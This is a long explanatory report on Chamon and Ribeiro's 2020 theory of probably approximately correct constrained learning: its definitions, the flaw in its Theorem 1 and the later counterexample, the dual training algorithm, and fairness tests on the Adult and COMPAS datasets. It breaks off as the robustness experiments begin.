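# "Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning" by Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro: the theory, the training method and their later correction

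## Learning from data under requirements before 2020

Constrained learning means training a model from data under stated requirements, such as a limit on the model's error rate for one group of people. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro of the University of Pennsylvania extended the standard theory of learning from data to such problems and derived a training method from it. Chamon has been an assistant professor at École Polytechnique in France since 2025, according to his University of Stuttgart profile.

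### Learning without requirements

Suppose a bank wants to predict from a loan application whether the applicant will default. It has a sample of past applications whose outcomes it knows. It also needs a hypothesis class, which is the set of models it can choose from, such as every rule that compares a weighted sum of the applicant's figures with a cutoff, or every setting of the weights in one neural network. Finally, it needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate.

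The bank cares about the average loss over future applicants, but it cannot compute this loss because it does not know their distribution. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) instead chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the sample. A rich enough class of models may contain one that fits the sample by luck but does badly on other applicants, and ERM may choose it.

The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework states when learning from a sample works. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if a learner with enough examples can, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a model whose true average loss is within ε of the best in the class. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution of the data, some finite number of examples must be enough. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the bank would have at least a 95% chance of getting a model whose error rate is within two percentage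 points of the best in the class, though even the best may be poor.

The number of examples this takes depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). For yes-or-no rules, it is the largest number of data points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "approve if income exceeds a cutoff" have VC dimension 1, because they can label one applicant either way, but no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Halving ε therefore quadruples the sample, while reducing δ adds relatively few examples.

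For binary classification with the 0-1 loss, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and ERM then learns it. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that this equivalence does not hold for learning problems in general, though VC dimension still gives upper bounds on the sample size needed for other losses.

### Adding requirements

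Suppose that 2% of the bank's applicants belong to one group, and that the bank must keep its error rate in that group at or below 20%. ERM gives this group little weight, since being wrong about half of the group adds only one percentage point to a model's overall error.

Chamon and Ribeiro write the general problem with a separate distribution for each requirement. Let H be the hypothesis class, f a model in it, x the input and y the correct answer. The learner should

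> minimize the average of ℓ₀(f(x), y) over D₀, among all f in H,
>
> subject to: the average of ℓᵢ(f(x), y) over Dᵢ is at most cᵢ, for i = 1, …, m,
>
> and ℓⱼ(f(x), y) is at most cⱼ for almost every (x, y) from Dⱼ, for j = m + 1, …, m + q.

The second line contains the average constraints. For the bank, D₀ is the distribution of all applicants, D₁ is the distribution of applicants from the small group, ℓ₁ is the 0-or-1 loss and c₁ = 0.2. The third line contains the pointwise constraints, which apply to each case separately. For example, switching the gender on the form should barely change the predicted chance of default for almost any applicant.

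A model is feasible if it meets all the constraints. The bank cannot check feasibility directly because it knows neither D₀ nor D₁, and only about 200 of the 10,000 past applications come from the group.

Before 2020, practitioners mostly handled requirements in one of two ways. The first was to build the required property into the model, so that it holds however the model is trained. For example, some image networks have a structure that guarantees the same output when a picture is rotated. Chamon and Ribeiro consider this approach impractical for large, opaque models. It also hardly works for the bank's requirement, because an error rate depends on who applies, so no architecture can guarantee it in advance.

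The second way is to add a fixed penalty to the loss, so that training minimizes the average loss plus a weight w times the quantity that the requirement limits. Existing software can do this without modification, and PAC theory applies to the sum. The trouble is that it applies only to the sum. Suppose the bank's class holds just three models, with the following error rates in percent:

| Model | Overall error | Group error | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 0.4 | Total, w = 0.5 |
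|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 19 | 22 | 25 |
| B | 16 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 21.5 | 22 | 22.5 |

At w = 0.4, models A and C have the same total, so a guarantee that the learner's total is close to the lowest possible applies equally to both. But A exceeds the 20% limit by ten percentage points, while C is well within it.

Model B in the table is the right choice because it is the most accurate model that meets the limit, but no weight selects it. Model A has the lowest total when the weight is below 0.4, and model C has the lowest when it is above 0.4. With several requirements, there may not even be a set of weights for which the penalized solution meets them all, as Chamon, Paternain and colleagues note in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning* (2020).

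In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Google, found constraints easier for practitioners to specify than penalty weights, because a constraint has an absolute meaning. Requiring a classifier to find 80% of the positive cases in India means the same thing whether it is the only constraint or one of a hundred. A penalty weight has no fixed meaning, and several weights can interact in ways that are hard to predict.

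### Multipliers and the duality gap

Optimization theory has an old method for finding the weights instead of guessing them. The Lagrangian of a constrained problem is the objective plus each constraint violation times a non-negative multiplier λ. For the bank it is

> overall error + λ × (group error − 20).

With λ fixed, minimizing the Lagrangian is a penalty problem like the one above. The bracket is zero or negative for every feasible model, so the minimum is a lower bound on the constrained optimum. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the highest lower bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the constrained optimum.

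The method works exactly on some problems, such as minimizing (t − 2)² subject to t ≤ 1. The constraint moves the solution from t = 2 to t = 1, where the objective is 1. The Lagrangian is (t − 2)² + λ(t − 1). For a given λ, it is smallest at t = 2 − λ/2, where it equals λ − λ²/4. This minimum value is largest at λ = 2, where it equals 1 and t = 1, so the duality gap is zero and the multiplier gives the correct t. A guessed weight could give the wrong t. For example, λ = 1 gives t = 1.5, which violates the constraint, and λ = 3 gives t = 0.5, which satisfies it but raises the objective to 2.25.

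The multiplier also measures how much the minimum value of the objective changes when the constraint is relaxed. If the multiplier is 2, relaxing the bound by a small amount lowers the minimum by about twice that amount. Relaxing the bound from 1 to 1.1 lowers the minimum from 1 to 0.81, a drop of 0.19 compared with the predicted 0.2.

For the bank's three models, the best multiplier is 0.4, which gives a dual value of 22 − 8 = 14. The best feasible model has an objective value of 16, so the method falls short by two percentage points.

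The gap depends on whether the lowest attainable cost, plotted against the bound, forms a convex curve. Choosing a multiplier amounts to raising a straight line, whose downward slope is the multiplier, until it touches the curve from below. The gap at a given bound is zero when some such line touches the curve there. If the curve has a dent, no line can reach the points inside it, and model B is one of those points.

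Suppose instead that the class contains the average of any two of its models and that the losses are convex, meaning that the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the two predictions' losses. Then averaging the best models for two different bounds gives a model that meets the bound halfway between them, with a loss no greater than the average of theirs, so the curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A further condition, Slater's, requires a strictly feasible point, which is a model that meets the constraints with room to spare. This rules out a curve that drops infinitely steeply at the bound, where no finite multiplier could match the slope.

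A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. Much of the work on constrained learning before 2020 was about coping with this and with the need to estimate the constraints, as well as the loss, from a sample.

### Guarantees that existed by 2020

The oldest constrained problem in statistics, due to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is to minimize the rate of one kind of error while keeping the rate of the other below a level α. A hospital, for instance, might minimize false alarms while limiting the rate of missed tumors. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, credit Cannon and colleagues (2002) with the first learning theory for this problem. Cannon and colleagues ran ERM over a class of finite VC dimension, loosening the limit on the sample error rate from α to α + ε₀/2. With high probability, the resulting classifier's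 rate for the constrained error was at most α + ε₀, and its rate for the other error was close to the best possible.

The requirement is loosened because the best model often has an error exactly at the limit, and its measured error on a finite sample will then exceed the limit about half the time. Without some slack, chance can exclude that model.

Tightening the sample limit can keep the true error rate below α itself, but Rigollet and Tong proved that it can also keep the second error rate well above the best. They constructed a case in which every classifier with a first error rate strictly below α has a second error rate at least α above the best, however large the sample. With yes-or-no errors, there may be no good model just under the limit. They avoided this problem by replacing the error count with a convex loss, for which tightening the limit slightly worsens the best achievable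 result only slightly.

Fairness researchers took up the same questions around 2018. In *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) studied the requirement that a model's loss on truly positive cases differ by at most ε between two groups. They too loosened the constraint on the sample, by an amount that covers the sampling error in each group. Their theorem then guarantees, with high probability, a nearly optimal loss and a difference between the groups that exceeds ε by no more than twice that amount. The guarantee holds for a single, ordinary model, but it assumes that the constrained problem on the sample is solved exactly. For error rates, that problem is non-convex and hard to solve, so in practice Donini and colleagues solved a convex approximation.

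Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, removed the non-convexity by letting the learner randomize. A randomized classifier draws a model from a list, with fixed probabilities, each time it makes a prediction. Averages over these draws are linear in the probabilities, so the problem is convex whatever the models' internal structure. In the bank's case, drawing A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4 gives a group error of exactly 20% and an overall error of 14%. This overall error is lower than model B's and equals the dual value, so the gap is zero.

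Agarwal and colleagues also loosened the sample constraints, and proved that both the excess error and the constraint violations shrink with more data. The violation for a small group shrinks slowly because it depends on the number of examples from that group. With 200 group members among 10,000 applicants, the usual square-root rate gives a sampling error on the order of 7% for the group's constraint, compared with 1% for the overall error.

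Cotter and colleagues extended the randomized approach to a wider range of goals and proved that a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough for m constraints. The bank's mixture of two models for one constraint is an example. Because an error count has no useful gradient, they used a smooth substitute to update the model and the real count to update the multipliers. They also offered a deterministic version, without guarantees, for settings where a randomized model is unwelcome.

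A bank might not want a randomized model because two identical applications can get different answers. If the bank instead draws one model and keeps it, it has a 60% chance of running model A, which breaks the limit. Randomizing also doesn't address sampling error. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) warns that a model that satisfies constraints on the training set should be expected to violate them slightly on new data, and finds that using separate data for the model and the multipliers helps in practice.

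Chamon and Ribeiro came to constrained learning through their work on duality. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), which they wrote with two co-authors, shows that a non-convex problem can have no duality gap. In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and collects rewards over time. The constraints set minimum levels for some of these rewards. The problem is non-convex because the long-run rewards are not a concave function of the policy. But they are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the set of achievable frequencies is convex. Any weighted average of two policies' rewards can therefore be achieved by some policy, which makes the highest attainable reward a concave function of the required minimums. The gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy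 exceeds every required minimum.

In early 2020 Chamon and colleagues carried the idea over to learning from samples. A problem that is non-convex in a network's weights can still be convex over functions: the average of two functions is again a function, and a sufficiently rich network can imitate it. For convex losses and average constraints, they bounded the distance between the dual value computed from N examples and the true constrained optimum by

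> (1 + sum of the multipliers) × L × ε + a sampling error of order √(log N / N).

Here ε measures how closely the network can imitate any function in the larger class, and L limits how fast the losses can change. The multipliers appear because they measure how much tightening the constraints raises the lowest achievable loss, so demanding requirements magnify the effect of the network's approximation error. A richer network reduces ε but has a higher VC dimension, which raises the sampling error.

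This bounds the optimal cost for one family of constraints. Chamon and Ribeiro wanted a general theory, modeled on PAC learning, that would also cover pointwise constraints and guarantee a single, non-randomized model that is both nearly optimal and nearly feasible.

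## The 2020 definition of constrained learnability and the claim about sample size

Chamon and Ribeiro kept the form of the PAC definition and added the requirements to it. Let P* be the lowest average loss among the models in the class that meet every constraint. They call a hypothesis class probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learnable if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some finite number of samples from each distribution is enough to obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model f in the class for which

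> the average of ℓ₀(f(x), y) over D₀ is at most P* + ε,
>
> the average of ℓᵢ(f(x), y) over Dᵢ is at most cᵢ + ε, for i = 1, …, m,
>
> and ℓⱼ(f(x), y) is at most cⱼ for all (x, y) outside a set of probability at most ε under Dⱼ, for j = m + 1, …, m + q.

The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the class, but it must work for all distributions.

The tolerance ε means different things in the last two lines. For an average constraint, it limits the size of the violation, so at ε = 0.05 the bank's 20% limit on the group's error rate becomes 25%. For a pointwise constraint, it limits how often violations occur, so switching the gender on the form may change the predicted chance of default by any amount for 5% of applicants.

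PAC learning alone does not give such a model, because it compares the learner with the best model in the whole class. Of the bank's three models, A has the lowest overall error, so a learner that returns A fully meets the PAC standard even though A breaks the limit on the group's error. Chamon and Ribeiro argue that a classifier, however accurate, serves no fairness purpose unless it meets the fairness requirement. The PACC definition therefore compares the learner with the best feasible model, which for the bank is B, with an overall error of 16%.

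The definition sets no lower limit on the loss. At ε = 0.05, a model with an overall error of 9% and a group error of 24% would qualify, although no feasible model has an overall error that low.

### Theorem 1 and what the formula implies

Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper states that, for bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable. It also names a learner, constrained ERM. This rule discards every model that breaks a constraint on the sample and picks the one with the lowest average sample loss from the rest. An average constraint applies to the sample average, and a pointwise constraint must hold at every sampled case. For a class of VC dimension d, the theorem promises that any solution of constrained ERM is good enough once the sample from each distribution contains at least

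> C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, where C is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. The expression is the same as for learning without constraints, and Chamon and Ribeiro concluded that constrained learning is as hard as unconstrained learning and no harder.

With C set to 1, the formula is useful for comparing cases but not for planning a study. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, it gives (10 + 3.0)/0.0025, or about 5,200 examples.

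The theorem's formula does not contain the number of constraints, but the proof gives a success probability of only 1 − (m + q)δ. Dividing δ equally among the sample averages restores the promised confidence, because the chance that at least one of them is misleading is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). With ten constraints and the objective, each of the eleven averages gets a failure probability of δ/11.

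| Case (d = 10, δ = 0.05, C = 1) | Examples from each distribution |
|---|---|
| The formula as stated, ε = 0.05 | 5,200 |
| Ten constraints, ε = 0.05 | 6,160 |
| A thousand constraints, ε = 0.05 | 7,960 |
| The formula as stated, ε = 0.025 | 20,800 |

Going from ten constraints to a thousand increases the required sample size far less than halving ε does, because the sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. Chamon and colleagues later made the sample size in the definition depend explicitly on the number of constraints. They remark that this rules out pathological problems that use an exponential number of constraints.

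The required sample size applies to each distribution separately, so a small group can require a very large general sample. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a general sample must contain about 260,000 people to include 5,200 of its members. A bank that can sample the group directly needs only the 5,200. The bank has 10,000 past applications, 200 of them from the group. For these numbers, solving the formula for ε gives about 3.6 percentage points for the overall error and about 25 for the group's error, which is more than the 20% limit itself.

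Constraints therefore "add little" only in the sense that each distribution needs about as many examples as an ordinary learning problem would, however many constraints there are. If a constraint concerns people who are rare in the data, collecting those examples can still take far more effort than collecting data for the original problem. The theorem also doesn't bound the computation required. For a neural network, even finding a model that meets the constraints on the sample can be hard, so Chamon and Ribeiro went on to develop a training method based on the dual problem.

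### The missing step in the proof

The easy direction of the equivalence is that every PACC learnable class is also PAC learnable. If the bounds are so high that every model meets them, P* is the best loss in the class, and near-optimality is the same requirement as in PAC learning. Chamon and colleagues give this argument in their later paper.

The proof of the other direction starts from uniform convergence, which means that with enough examples the sample average is within ε of the true average for every model in the class at once. Chamon and Ribeiro derive it from a finite VC dimension, which they treat as a consequence of PAC learnability. That implication can fail outside binary classification with the 0-1 loss, and uniform convergence is then an extra assumption.

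Near-feasibility follows from uniform convergence. Constrained ERM returns a model whose average constraint losses on the sample are at most cᵢ, so its population averages are at most cᵢ + ε. For a pointwise constraint, the proof applies the same reasoning to the share of cases in which the constraint holds. That share is 100% on the sample, so it is at least 1 − ε in the population.

The proof then states that near-optimality follows "immediately" as well. For ordinary ERM it does, through a chain of three comparisons:

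1. The chosen model's true loss is at most its sample loss plus ε.
2. Its sample loss is at most the sample loss of the best model, since ERM could have chosen that model.
3. The best model's sample loss is at most its true loss plus ε.

This gives a true loss within 2ε of the best, and a larger constant C reduces this to ε. For constrained ERM, the second comparison holds only if the best feasible model also meets the constraints on the sample. A model whose true average equals the bound violates them on about half of samples.

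The rule can fail even for a class of two models, as in this example constructed for this report. The constraint is that the average score may be at most 1/2. Model A always has loss 0, and its constraint score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Model B always has loss 1 and score 0. Both models are feasible, so P* = 0 and A is the right choice.

With an odd number of examples, the share of ones in A's scores cannot equal 1/2 and is equally likely to fall above or below it. When it falls above, constrained ERM discards A and returns B. This happens half the time whether there are 11 examples or 1,000,001, but PACC learning requires the failure probability to fall below any chosen δ. Without the constraint, learning the same class is trivial, since one example is enough to tell which model has the lower loss.

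The bank example has the same problem in a milder form. Model B's true group error is exactly 20%, so among 200 group members it makes more than 40 errors nearly half the time. When that happens, constrained ERM usually returns model C, with an overall error of 20% instead of 16%. If the class contained only A and B, usually no model would satisfy the constraint on the sample. Chamon and colleagues also note that the sample problem can have no solution even when the true problem has one.

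How much losing B matters depends on the other models in the class. If the bank also had a model with a group error of 18% and an overall error of 16.2%, losing B would make little difference. The rule fails badly when tightening the bound makes the lowest achievable loss jump, as Rigollet and Tong had found it can.

This problem arises with average constraints but not with pointwise ones. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026), which Chamon and Ribeiro co-wrote, observes that a constraint that holds almost everywhere also holds on any finite sample. Constrained ERM can therefore always choose the best feasible model. Given uniform convergence, the argument for Theorem 1 then works when all the constraints are pointwise.

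### The authors' own counterexample

Chamon and colleagues published their own counterexample in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (*IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, 2023). They first posted the paper in March 2021. The third version, from March 2022, has the example with different numbers, and the fifth, from October 2022, has the final numbers.

Each model in the example multiplies two inputs by weights θ₁ and θ₂ and adds the results. The class contains only two models, with weights (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the loss is the absolute value of the output. In half of the cases the inputs are (τ, −τ), with τ uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. In the other half they are (0, α), with α uniform between 0 and 1/4.

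With weights (1, 1), the output is zero in the first half of the cases and α in the second. Since α averages 1/8, the average loss is 1/16. With weights (1, 0), the output is τ in the first half and zero in the second. Since the absolute value of τ averages 1/4 in the first half, the average loss is 1/8.

There are two average constraints, and both involve τ. In the population τ averages zero, and the constraints reduce to θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1. Both models satisfy them, so the optimum is 1/16. On a sample in which τ has average t, the constraints become

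> θ₁ ≥ 1 + tθ₂ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + tθ₁.

For the weights (1, 1), the left-hand constraint requires t ≤ 0 and the right-hand one requires t ≥ 0. Because τ has a continuous distribution, t is exactly zero with probability zero. Constrained ERM therefore rejects the better model on essentially every sample and returns (1, 0), with twice the optimal loss, however many examples it has. (The paper gives the lasting error as 3/8, a figure left over from the earlier numbers. With the final ones it is 1/16.)

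The failure is certain here because the two constraints share the same draws of τ. With separate draws for each constraint, the better model would remain feasible about a quarter of the time, still far too rarely for PACC learning. Chamon and colleagues conclude, contrary to Theorem 1, that constrained ERM is generally not a PACC learner even when ERM can learn the class without constraints.

### Loosening the constraints on the sample

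The remedy, which Cannon and colleagues had used for the Neyman-Pearson problem in 2002, is to replace each bound cᵢ on the sample average with cᵢ + ε/2 and leave the pointwise constraints as they are. This assumes there are enough examples for every sample average to lie within ε/2 of the true average, for all models at once.

The best feasible model has true constraint averages of at most cᵢ, so its sample averages are at most cᵢ + ε/2 and the rule can no longer exclude it. The chosen model therefore has a sample loss no higher than the best feasible model's. Each model's sample loss is within ε/2 of its true loss, so the chosen model's true loss is at most P* + ε. Its constraint averages are at most cᵢ + ε/2 on the sample and hence at most cᵢ + ε in the population. The chosen model satisfies the pointwise constraints at every sample point, so it violates them in the population with probability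 at most ε/2.

These are the conditions of the 2020 definition. Requiring agreement within ε/2 instead of ε multiplies the sample size in the formula by four, which only changes the constant C. PAC and PACC learnability are therefore still equivalent under that definition wherever PAC learnability implies uniform convergence, and the sample size depends on d, δ and ε in the same way. However, the theorem's claim about its learning rule does not hold. Chamon and Ribeiro had mentioned the theorem of Donini and colleagues as a similar result for a particular constraint, but that theorem already loosened the constraint on the sample.

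In the coin example with ε = 0.05, the sample limit rises from 0.5 to 0.525. With 5,200 examples, model A's average score exceeds this limit less than once in 5,000 tries, so the loosened rule almost always returns A.

The guarantee still allows a small violation. A bank that needs a true group error of at most 20% could set the bound at 15% with ε = 0.05. But the guarantee would then compare the bank's model with the best one that meets the 15% bound, which is C.

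### Why the authors have reservations

Chamon and colleagues discuss loosening the constraints in their later paper but do not adopt it. One reason is that their changed definition requires the model's loss to be within ε of P* in both directions (apart from a fixed error that they allow in "near-PACC" learning), so a loss well below P* counts as a failure. Loosening allows models that slightly break the constraints, some of which may have a much lower loss than any feasible model. For convex problems, known results relate the amount of loosening to the change in the optimal loss, but most modern models lead to non-convex problems.

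Boero and colleagues call the 2020 notion weaker for this reason and argue that the lower limit is needed to certify convergence to the true constrained optimum. The limit matters for measuring how much a requirement raises the loss, but someone who only wants a usable model has less reason to object to a low loss if a violation of at most ε is acceptable.

The two-sided definition is also impossible for any learning rule to satisfy on all distributions. Suppose model A's score in the coin example is 1 with probability 1/2 + 10⁻⁶ instead of 1/2. A is now infeasible, P* jumps from 0 to 1, and only B satisfies the two-sided definition. A thousand examples cannot distinguish this coin from a fair one, for which only A satisfies it. For any sample size there is a bias too small to detect, so no finite number of examples is enough for every distribution, even though the class has only two models.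 Under the 2020 definition, A is acceptable in both cases.

Boero and colleagues report a similar failure for pointwise constraints, where uniform convergence is not enough for PACC learnability under their two-sided definition. A model can break such a constraint in a region too rare to appear in the sample. The equivalence in Theorem 1 thus depends on the one-sided definition. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) argue in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* that sample sizes for dual methods depend on the distributions even in results stated as uniform.

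Choosing the slack is also a practical problem under either definition. Chamon and colleagues note that tight estimates of the sampling error are rarely available. The bank's three models have a VC dimension of at most 1, so with 200 group members, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the formula gives a sampling error of about 14 percentage points. Adding this to the 20% limit gives a sample limit of 34%. Model A has a true group error of 30%, but it passes that test about nine times in ten. It also has the lowest overall error, so the loosened rule will usually select it.

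## The 2020 training method and its tests on fairness and robustness

A bank with three models can carry out constrained ERM, with or without loosened bounds, by checking each model. A neural network has infinitely many weight settings, so training searches among them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This often reaches a low loss, but it doesn't steer the weights toward meeting the constraints. For a simple constraint, such as a cap on the size of the weights, a program can move the weights back to the nearest allowed setting after each step. Chamon and Ribeiro point out that there is usually no straightforward way to do this for constraints such as fairness.

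Chamon and Ribeiro turned instead to the dual problem, which needs only ordinary training without constraints. Because a network's loss is not convex in its weights, the dual value on a sample may be well below the constrained optimum on that sample. They therefore compared the sample's dual value directly with their target, the constrained optimum for the whole population.

### Algorithm 1

When computed on a sample, the Lagrangian uses sample averages instead of true averages. Each average constraint has one multiplier, while a pointwise constraint has one for every example. With 10,000 past applications, the bank's rule about switching the gender on the form would therefore add 10,000 multipliers.

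Algorithm 1 repeats three steps:

1. Train the network on the weighted loss, with the multipliers held fixed, until the Lagrangian is within ρ of its lowest possible value.
2. Measure on the sample how far each constraint's loss lies above or below its bound.
3. Add η times this difference to the constraint's multiplier, or η/N times for each of the N examples of a pointwise constraint. If the result is negative, use zero.

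A violated constraint therefore gets more weight in the next round, and a constraint satisfied with slack gets less. For any fixed model, the Lagrangian is a linear function of the multipliers. The dual function is the minimum of these linear functions over all models, so it is concave, and the differences measured in step 2 give its slope. Finding the best multipliers means maximizing this concave function, which is a convex problem even though training the network is not.

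The earlier one-variable example, minimizing (t − 2)² subject to t ≤ 1, shows the steps at work. Training is exact here, since the Lagrangian is smallest at t = 2 − λ/2. With η = 1 and a multiplier that starts at 0, the first four rounds are:

| Round | Multiplier | t | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The multiplier approaches 2 and t approaches 1, although every t along the way slightly violates the constraint. A step size of 2 would reach the solution in one update, while a step size of 4 would make the multiplier alternate between 0 and 4 forever. Chamon and Ribeiro start all multipliers at 1, and the later version by Chamon and colleagues starts them at 0.

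With the bank's three models, no weight selects B, and the algorithm never settles on one model. A raises the multiplier above 0.4, and C then lowers it again. The theory rules out such cases by assuming convexity.

### Theorem 2 and the fixed error

Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper involves two classes of functions. The class H sets the standard of comparison, because P* is the lowest loss of any feasible function in it. It can be very large, such as all continuous functions. The class P contains only the functions that the network can represent. The theorem assumes the following:

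- Every loss lies between 0 and B, is convex in the prediction, and changes by at most M times the change in the prediction. The main loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at no less than some fixed rate.
- H is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members.
- P is a PAC learnable part of H, and for every function in H the network has a setting whose output is within ν of that function at every input.
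- Some setting of the network is strictly feasible even after every bound is lower by Mν, and for every sample some setting is strictly feasible on that sample.

The losses must be convex in the prediction but need not be convex in the weights, so the theorem can cover neural networks. It does not cover the bank's limit on an error rate, because an error rate is an average of the 0-1 loss, which is not convex. Chamon and Ribeiro treated non-convex losses in a later paper.

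Under these assumptions, Theorem 2 states that the dual problem on the sample is a near-PACC learner. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting model's constraint violations are within ε, as in PACC learning, but its loss may be as high as P* + ε₀ + ε, where

> ε₀ = (1 + sum of the multipliers) × M × ν.

This is the approximation term from the bound of early 2020, extended to pointwise constraints. The number of examples needed follows the formula in Theorem 1, with the VC dimension of P in place of that of H. More data reduces ε but not ε₀.

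The fixed error in the proof comes from using the network in place of H. The population problem over H is convex and has a strictly feasible solution, so its duality gap is zero. Replacing a function in H with the network's closest approximation changes each loss by at most Mν. The Lagrangian weights the main loss by one and each constraint's loss by its multiplier, which gives the factor in brackets. Replacing the population averages with sample averages then adds ε. The multipliers in the formula belong to a problem with each bound lowered by Mν, because the network's approximation error has the same effect on the Lagrangian as stricter bounds.

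If Mν is 0.01, the one-variable example, with its multiplier of about 2, has a fixed error of about 0.03. Tightening its constraint from t ≤ 1 to t ≤ 0 raises the multiplier to 4 and the fixed error to about 0.05.

The choice of network therefore depends on the amount of data and the strictness of the constraints. A simpler network does better when data is scarce, because ε is then the larger error. With plenty of data or very strict constraints, ε₀ is larger, so a richer network does better. Chamon and colleagues later added that scarce data can also be a reason to relax the requirements. If all the constraints are averages, the network only has to be within ν of each function on average, not at every input.

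### What Theorem 3 guarantees about training

Theorem 3 describes the result of running Algorithm 1 for a limited number of rounds. For any chosen β > 0, the Lagrangian reaches, with probability at least 1 − δ, a value between

> P* − ρ − β − ηS − ε and P* + ρ + ε₀ + ε.

Here S is of order B² for each constraint. The number of rounds is at most U/(2ηβ) + 1, where U is the squared distance from the starting multipliers to the best ones. Halving the step size halves the ηS term but roughly doubles this limit. For the one-variable example with η = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 21 rounds, although the dual value is within 0.1 of the optimum by the third round.

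The theorem assumes that in every round, whatever the multipliers, training brings the Lagrangian within ρ of its lowest value over all weight settings. This is usually impossible to check for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro argue that the assumption is reasonable because each round minimizes a weighted loss, which is an ordinary training problem, and gradient descent has a good record on those. If training sometimes stops at a poor solution, ρ is large and the range above is too wide to be useful.

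The guarantee applies to the last set of weights and multipliers, whereas Agarwal and colleagues needed a randomized mixture of models. But it bounds the Lagrangian, which is the loss plus the weighted constraint violations, so a low loss could offset a violation. A more detailed version in the paper's appendix also states that the solution is approximately feasible, but the proof there covers only the value of the Lagrangian. The authors later treated finding such a solution, known as primal recovery, as a separate problem.

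### Fairness tests

Chamon and Ribeiro first tested the method on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and required its predictions to stay nearly the same when they reversed a person's recorded gender. The constraint was pointwise, meaning that for almost every person, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, could be at most 0.001. For a yes-or-no prediction, this keeps the two probabilities within about 2.2 percentage points of each other, so reversing the recorded gender can change the predicted class only for people with a predicted probability close to 50%.

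Reversing gender changed the predicted class for about 8% of the test set without the constraint and about 0.1% with it. A constraint on the average divergence, with a bound of 0.0005, reduced the share to 0.2%.

Chamon and Ribeiro also used the multipliers to see where the constraint was hard to meet. Almost 96% of the multipliers were zero at the end of training, so the constraint was active for about 4% of the training examples. The people with the largest multipliers were more often married, non-white or born outside the United States, and more often had a master's degree. They concluded that the classifier had to overcome other prejudices in the data that are correlated with sexism.

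The multipliers alone don't support this conclusion. A large multiplier identifies a person for whom ignoring gender raises the training loss considerably, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be prejudice in the recorded outcomes, or a real difference in how income relates to gender within that group.

Hiding recorded gender from the network is a much simpler way to make predictions independent of it. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge this, but note that masking can create fairness problems of its own and that their method also provides the multipliers. The Adult test is therefore good evidence that the algorithm can enforce a pointwise constraint on new data, but weak evidence that this task requires it.

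The second dataset, COMPAS, contains criminal records used to predict whether a person will reoffend. Here Chamon and Ribeiro used average constraints and considered 13 changes to a person's record: reversing gender, switching between each pair of four racial categories, and doing both at once. The table gives the share of predictions that changed in some of these cases.

| Change to the record | Without constraints | With constraints |
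|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21.4% | 0% |
| African-American and Caucasian switched | 10.9% | 0% |
| African-American and Hispanic switched | 14.3% | 0.02% |
| Gender, plus African-American and Caucasian switched | 28.8% | 0.02% |

Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.9%, a modest price for removing almost all of this sensitivity.

The multipliers are easier to interpret with so few constraints. When the constraints covered gender and race separately, the one on gender had the largest multiplier. The multipliers for two of the racial switches were zero, meaning that the other constraints were enough to ensure those two were met. When Chamon and Ribeiro added constraints that changed gender and race together, the largest multiplier was for changing gender along with the switch between African-American and Caucasian. The multiplier for that racial switch alone stayed above zero, which they took as a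 sign of racial bias that does not depend on gender.

A classifier can pass these tests and still be unfair in other ways, such as by making more mistakes about one group than another. Chamon and Ribeiro write that training a model under constraints does not necessarily make it safe or fair, because much depends on which constraints someone chooses.

### Robustness tests

The robustness experiments concern small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. Chamon and Ribeiro produced these changes with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the classifier's loss while changing no pixel by more than a set amount. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They minimized the loss on clean images, subject to an upper bound on the average loss on attacked images.

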